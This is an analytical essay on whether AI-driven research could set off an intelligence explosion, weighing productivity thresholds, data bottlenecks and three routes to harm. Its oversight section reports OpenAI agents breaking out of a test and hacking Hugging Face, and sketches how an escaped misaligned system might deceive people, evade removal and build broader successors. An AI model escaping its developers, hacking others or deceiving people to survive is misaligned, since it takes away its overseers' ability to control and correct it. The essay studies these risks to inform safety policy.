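The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 of a point, which raises research effort by 1%, just enough to keep progress at its existing rate as ideas get harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

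To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time of its release Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

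Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so 9% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Research also speeds up less than engineers do, because it needs chips as well as people.

#### Why the figure is probably rising

An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point changed along the way. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the average would still be 9%, but the gain per point would have risen from about 5% to about 13%. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is happening. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to help anyone with research.

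The October polls at Anthropic also suggest a rise. Staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per ECI point, productivity doubles about every five points, or every four months at the recent ECI trend. The polls would put Anthropic near the threshold if taken literally, but they have all the weaknesses of self-reports, and they measure how productive people feel in their own jobs.

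The 15% threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table changes only the yearly growth in efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Some of these estimates cover only the main training run, while others cover every stage of building a model.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
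|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the highest estimate is right, but such acceleration is a long way off if the lowest is right. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which may mean that companies now need more effort for each gain in efficiency. In that case the threshold would be higher. The calculation helps show which measurements matter, but it is only weak evidence that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself.

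#### Naam's larger gap

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post for Noahpinion the same month.

The difference is less mysterious than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to how much credit AI gets for research. Cunningham and colleagues applied engineers' fourfold gain to all of research effort. But one estimate they cite is that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training models. If the gain applies only to that third, research effort rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. If engineers are also only twice as fast, it rises by a factor of 1.26. The table shows the effect on the gap (these rows are an illustration, not Naam's own calculation):

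| Engineers' speedup | Share of research it applies to | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | A third | 2.9% | 5 times |
| 2 times | A third | 1.5% | 10 times |

So two plausible changes are enough to make a small gap as large as Naam's. A higher return to research would shrink the gap again.

Naam thinks AI deserves less credit, partly because of OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, he would have expected that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. July's results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of 2026.

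If an agent succeeds at each short task 86% of the time and failures are independent, it completes a chain of ten without help only about 22% of the time. Naam infers that AI is far from running research that lasts weeks or months. He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in benchmarks. The data also include interventions that the agent didn't need, since a researcher who sees a quicker route may step in even though the agent would have got there eventually.

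His evidence is more relevant to whether acceleration can sustain itself than to whether AI has already sped up progress. An assistant that needs correcting on every task can still halve the time the task takes, which is how AI seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research. But if the number of people stays fixed, the time they spend on corrections eventually limits how much AI labour a company can use. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without more people only if agents need less and less help, and OpenAI's data showed no clear improvement in this by July.

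The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion summarises, expects improvement to come suddenly. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and he thinks AI research is similar because its results are easy to check. It is easy to check whether training code runs faster, but harder to check whether a research question was well chosen, and current agents are bad at choosing what to investigate.

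More precise evidence would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure the benefit of extra capability, which is missing from their calculation. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much they achieve. Detecting a 15% difference would take a large trial, since the interval for the returning developers in METR's later trial was 47 percentage points wide.

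## Whether an explosion confined to AI research would be catastrophic

An AI system whose only skill was improving AI algorithms could not start an epidemic or seize a government. It might still set off an intelligence explosion, since the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. The harm would depend on how soon better algorithms produced broad capabilities, and on how much damage a system could do with the skills closest to AI research, such as breaking into computers.

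### When faster algorithms improve everything else

Cunningham and colleagues work out when an acceleration in algorithms would also accelerate broad capabilities, C₂. They add a third term to the condition for the narrow loop:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

The quantity ε(C₂, A) is the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The third term measures how the passthrough changes as algorithms improve. If the passthrough is constant, the term is zero and broad capability accelerates whenever algorithmic efficiency does. If the passthrough falls, the term is negative, and algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capability does not.

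Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.1, so that algorithmic efficiency grows about 7% faster after each doubling. Suppose also that every 1% gain in efficiency reduces the passthrough by 0.2%, which lowers the total to 0.9. Each doubling then reduces the passthrough by 13%, so broad capability grows about 7% more slowly than before, even though algorithms are improving faster.

Cunningham and colleagues think an explosion could stay confined to AI research if practical fields lack data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass people at improving algorithms without surpassing them at much else. When they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, their best guess is that the passthrough is roughly constant. But benchmarks need answers that somebody can score, so the index is weak evidence about skills such as management.

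Slow feedback is one reason a field may lack data. For example, an AI system might improve at a skill in rounds, each time spending ten days working out what to try and then waiting for a result. An explosion that made the planning a hundred times faster would not shorten the wait.

| Skill | Wait for a result | Rounds a year before | Rounds a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 2.4 hours | 36 | about 1,800 |
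| Biology | 90 days | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Management | 1 year | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The system now improves 50 times as fast at code and mathematics, 11% faster at biology and 3% faster at management. Running many experiments at once would help in biology, but somebody would have to build the laboratories, and an experiment that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for it.

If each skill takes 40 rounds to learn, biology takes about eleven years before the explosion and almost ten afterwards. But if the automated researchers discover an algorithm that learns as much from one result as the old one did from ten, the system needs four rounds, and it can learn biology in a year and management in four years. Sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, therefore matters far more here than how fast it runs.

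### The case that abilities would spread

People show that much better sample efficiency is possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that automated AI researchers would probably find an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do, and that the algorithm would also work well outside software. The argument distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on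 the savanna, and people now use the same ability to learn string theory.

Developers could test much of this on computers alone. They could develop a learning method on code and mathematics, then see whether systems trained with it could also learn to use accounting software, a complicated online game or an awkward government computer system. A method that worked on such different tasks would probably work on practical tasks too.

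The system would still need examples of that work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and surroundings, four months would yield about 300 years of experience for each job. Many companies would refuse to share these records, because their private data protects them from competitors. But they might let an AI company train a system for their exclusive use, and once one firm in an industry agreed to this, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

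If so, AI would become generally intelligent during the explosion or soon after, and the narrow start would offer little protection.

Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, since little of the existing data demonstrates good research judgement. It also expects two problems once the explosion is under way:

- AI systems understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages about them. When AI invents a new method, there will be no textbooks or tutorials to learn it from.
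- Developers now improve their training data by paying experts or by copying good human work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

Forethought thinks these problems would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so the steps still get shorter. This reasoning assumes that the problems lengthen every step by about the same factor. If that factor grew by 40% with each step, because each new method was further from anything people had written about, a step that would have been a quarter shorter than the one before would instead be 5% longer.

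### The case that they would not

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that they cannot practise most jobs inside a data centre. For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Learning a job from that material is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better sample efficiency would not help without relevant examples to learn from. Code is different because the text is the work itself.

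Simulated practice is the obvious substitute, but developers need a way to tell whether a system is learning the right thing from it. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. In a field with no outside check, a system could raise its scores for a year without getting better at the job. (The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Some information also does not exist until somebody acts, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has offered them.

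The history of AI gives this view some support. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that researchers solve the fields they focus on and seldom solve others by accident. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that building them depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing the work produces "slop".

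Reed's argument is strong against the idea that a system could leave the data centre already able to run a company, but weaker against a system that learns on the job. A new manager also lacks a complete record of the steps, and becomes competent through trial and error. Reed doubts that automated researchers could design such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But customers bring AI companies new real problems every day.

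The two sides therefore disagree mostly about time. Reed accepts that AI will eventually surpass people in every area, but he expects this to require wide use in the economy. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, collecting the data and learning to use it would involve many small delays, which could add several years to the process. Forethought estimates that the same gap would last about a year in competitive industries. A few years of warning would be valuable, but only if people outside the AI companies knew that the explosion had begun.

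### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous: change could outrun society's ability to adapt, people could lose oversight of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. They also note that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber operations (attacking and defending computer systems) long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Cyber operations are the most important test of whether narrow skill would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They rely on programming, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked.

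#### Change that outruns adaptation

An explosion could bring forward cyber attacks, biological attacks and mass job losses, leaving less time to prepare. The cyber attacks would require only narrow skill. Chan and colleagues think defenders might keep up, because AI would speed up both sides, but they add that human organisations could slow the defence. For example, an AI system might find a software flaw and write a fix within an hour. An attacker can use the flaw immediately, while a hospital may need weeks to test the fix and install it on every machine. The damage could be severe, but it is less clear that it would be catastrophic and permanent, because people can usually disconnect and restore computers.

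The mismatch is worse in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Designing a virus requires skill in biology, where feedback is slow, so a strictly narrow explosion would increase this danger less. Job losses across the economy would require broad capabilities almost by definition, because a narrow system could replace programmers and mathematicians but not most other workers.

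#### Loss of oversight

Loss of oversight is the danger that least requires general intelligence. As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and gradually lose the expertise to recognise it. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could pass those goals on to its successors with little more than skill at AI research.

Escaping from the developer's computers takes skill at cyber operations, which current systems already have to some degree. In July 2026, OpenAI agents well short of general intelligence broke out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

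Losing control of one system is far from the worst outcomes Chan and colleagues consider, which include human extinction. Escaped systems would need chips and electricity, which people supply and could cut off. To survive determined efforts to remove them, they would probably have to deceive or persuade people, make plans that worked in unfamiliar situations, and eventually control physical equipment. A system that was superhuman only at coding would have trouble with most of these tasks.

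But an escaped system might not have to do those things itself. If it was good enough at AI research and could get the computing power and data, it could build a successor with broader skills. The safety of a narrow system therefore depends, again, on how quickly abilities spread. People would have a good chance of noticing if training a broadly capable successor took years of practice in the outside world, but they might not notice if it took a few weeks in a data centre that nobody was monitoring closely.

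#### Erosion of checks on power

Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only while it cannot vastly outthink them. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Narrow skill might be enough for that, but other threats they describe would require broader abilities. Someone with secret access to a leading system could use it to persuade key officials, but the system would need to understand people. A ruler could automate the work of the state and so depend on fewer people's cooperation, but the AI would need to be competent at a very wide range of jobs.

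The spread of AI technology normally limits such advantages. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If the leader's progress became ten times faster and everyone else stayed four months behind, that gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Followers might also speed up by copying the leader's methods or using its products, but a company in the middle of an explosion would have strong reasons to withhold both.

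The prospect of a decisive lead could also tempt rivals to attack first, even if the AI system were good only at AI research. A government might learn that a rival's AI research had accelerated sharply without knowing whether the resulting systems were good at anything else, and it could easily assume that they were.

Cyber operations could do serious harm along all three routes without general intelligence. But the strongest argument that a narrow explosion would be catastrophic still depends on broad abilities arriving later, when people can no longer supervise them.

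### General intelligence without an explosion

In the reverse case, AI reaches general intelligence at a steady pace and no explosion follows. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that AI smarter than people could threaten human survival however it came about. Even a general system that took ten years to develop could cause mass job losses, help someone build a biological weapon, or escape its developers' control.

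In November 2026, Noah Smith, an economics writer, went further in his blog Noahpinion and questioned whether the debate about an explosion matters much. He argued that steady progress would lead to much the same result. Nobody calls AI's rapid rise in mathematics an intelligence explosion, yet Smith expects that at the present rate AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also argued that a steadily improving technology can produce a series of abrupt local changes. Factories, for example, adopted electricity once it became worthwhile, and their productivity then rose quickly.

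Smith's other argument is that slowing AI down would achieve little if an explosion is possible. Halving the present speed would double the time left before the explosion. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe anyone could organise one.

The main reply is that the speed of progress determines how much time people have to correct mistakes. If developers need six months to notice, understand and fix a dangerous flaw in their models, the newest models will be half a year more advanced by then at today's pace. If progress is ten times faster, those models will have made what is now five years' worth of progress, and the fix may no longer work on them. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which becomes less practical when capabilities jump suddenly.

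Outside the laboratory, too, a society might manage a change over fifteen years that would overwhelm it in one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the cost of moving workers into new jobs rises with the speed of change. They compare it to the China shock, when competition from Chinese imports eliminated many American manufacturing jobs faster than local economies could replace them. They also expect laws, regulators and democratic procedures to lag behind.

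Smith partly accepts this reply, granting that if progress is steady, slowing down might allow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, to catch up, whereas a sudden explosion would leave it behind at once. If so, an explosion is more dangerous than steady progress, even if both end with equally capable systems. The two to five years that he dismisses also look more valuable, because they would come before the explosion, when people could still follow the research and check its results.

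Smith's claim that only a halt would help depends on there being a single threshold, after which nobody can slow the process down. If the feedback strengthens gradually, or in spurts that stall, restraint may be useful at many points. Chan and colleagues propose limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways for governments to pause particular research in data centres. Smith could fairly answer that competition between companies and countries would make such limits hard to enforce. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it is no reason to think a fast explosion would be as safe as slow progress.

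Extra time alone does not make anyone safe. If AI companies used it to build more capable systems and learned little about controlling them, steady progress could eventually end as badly as an explosion.
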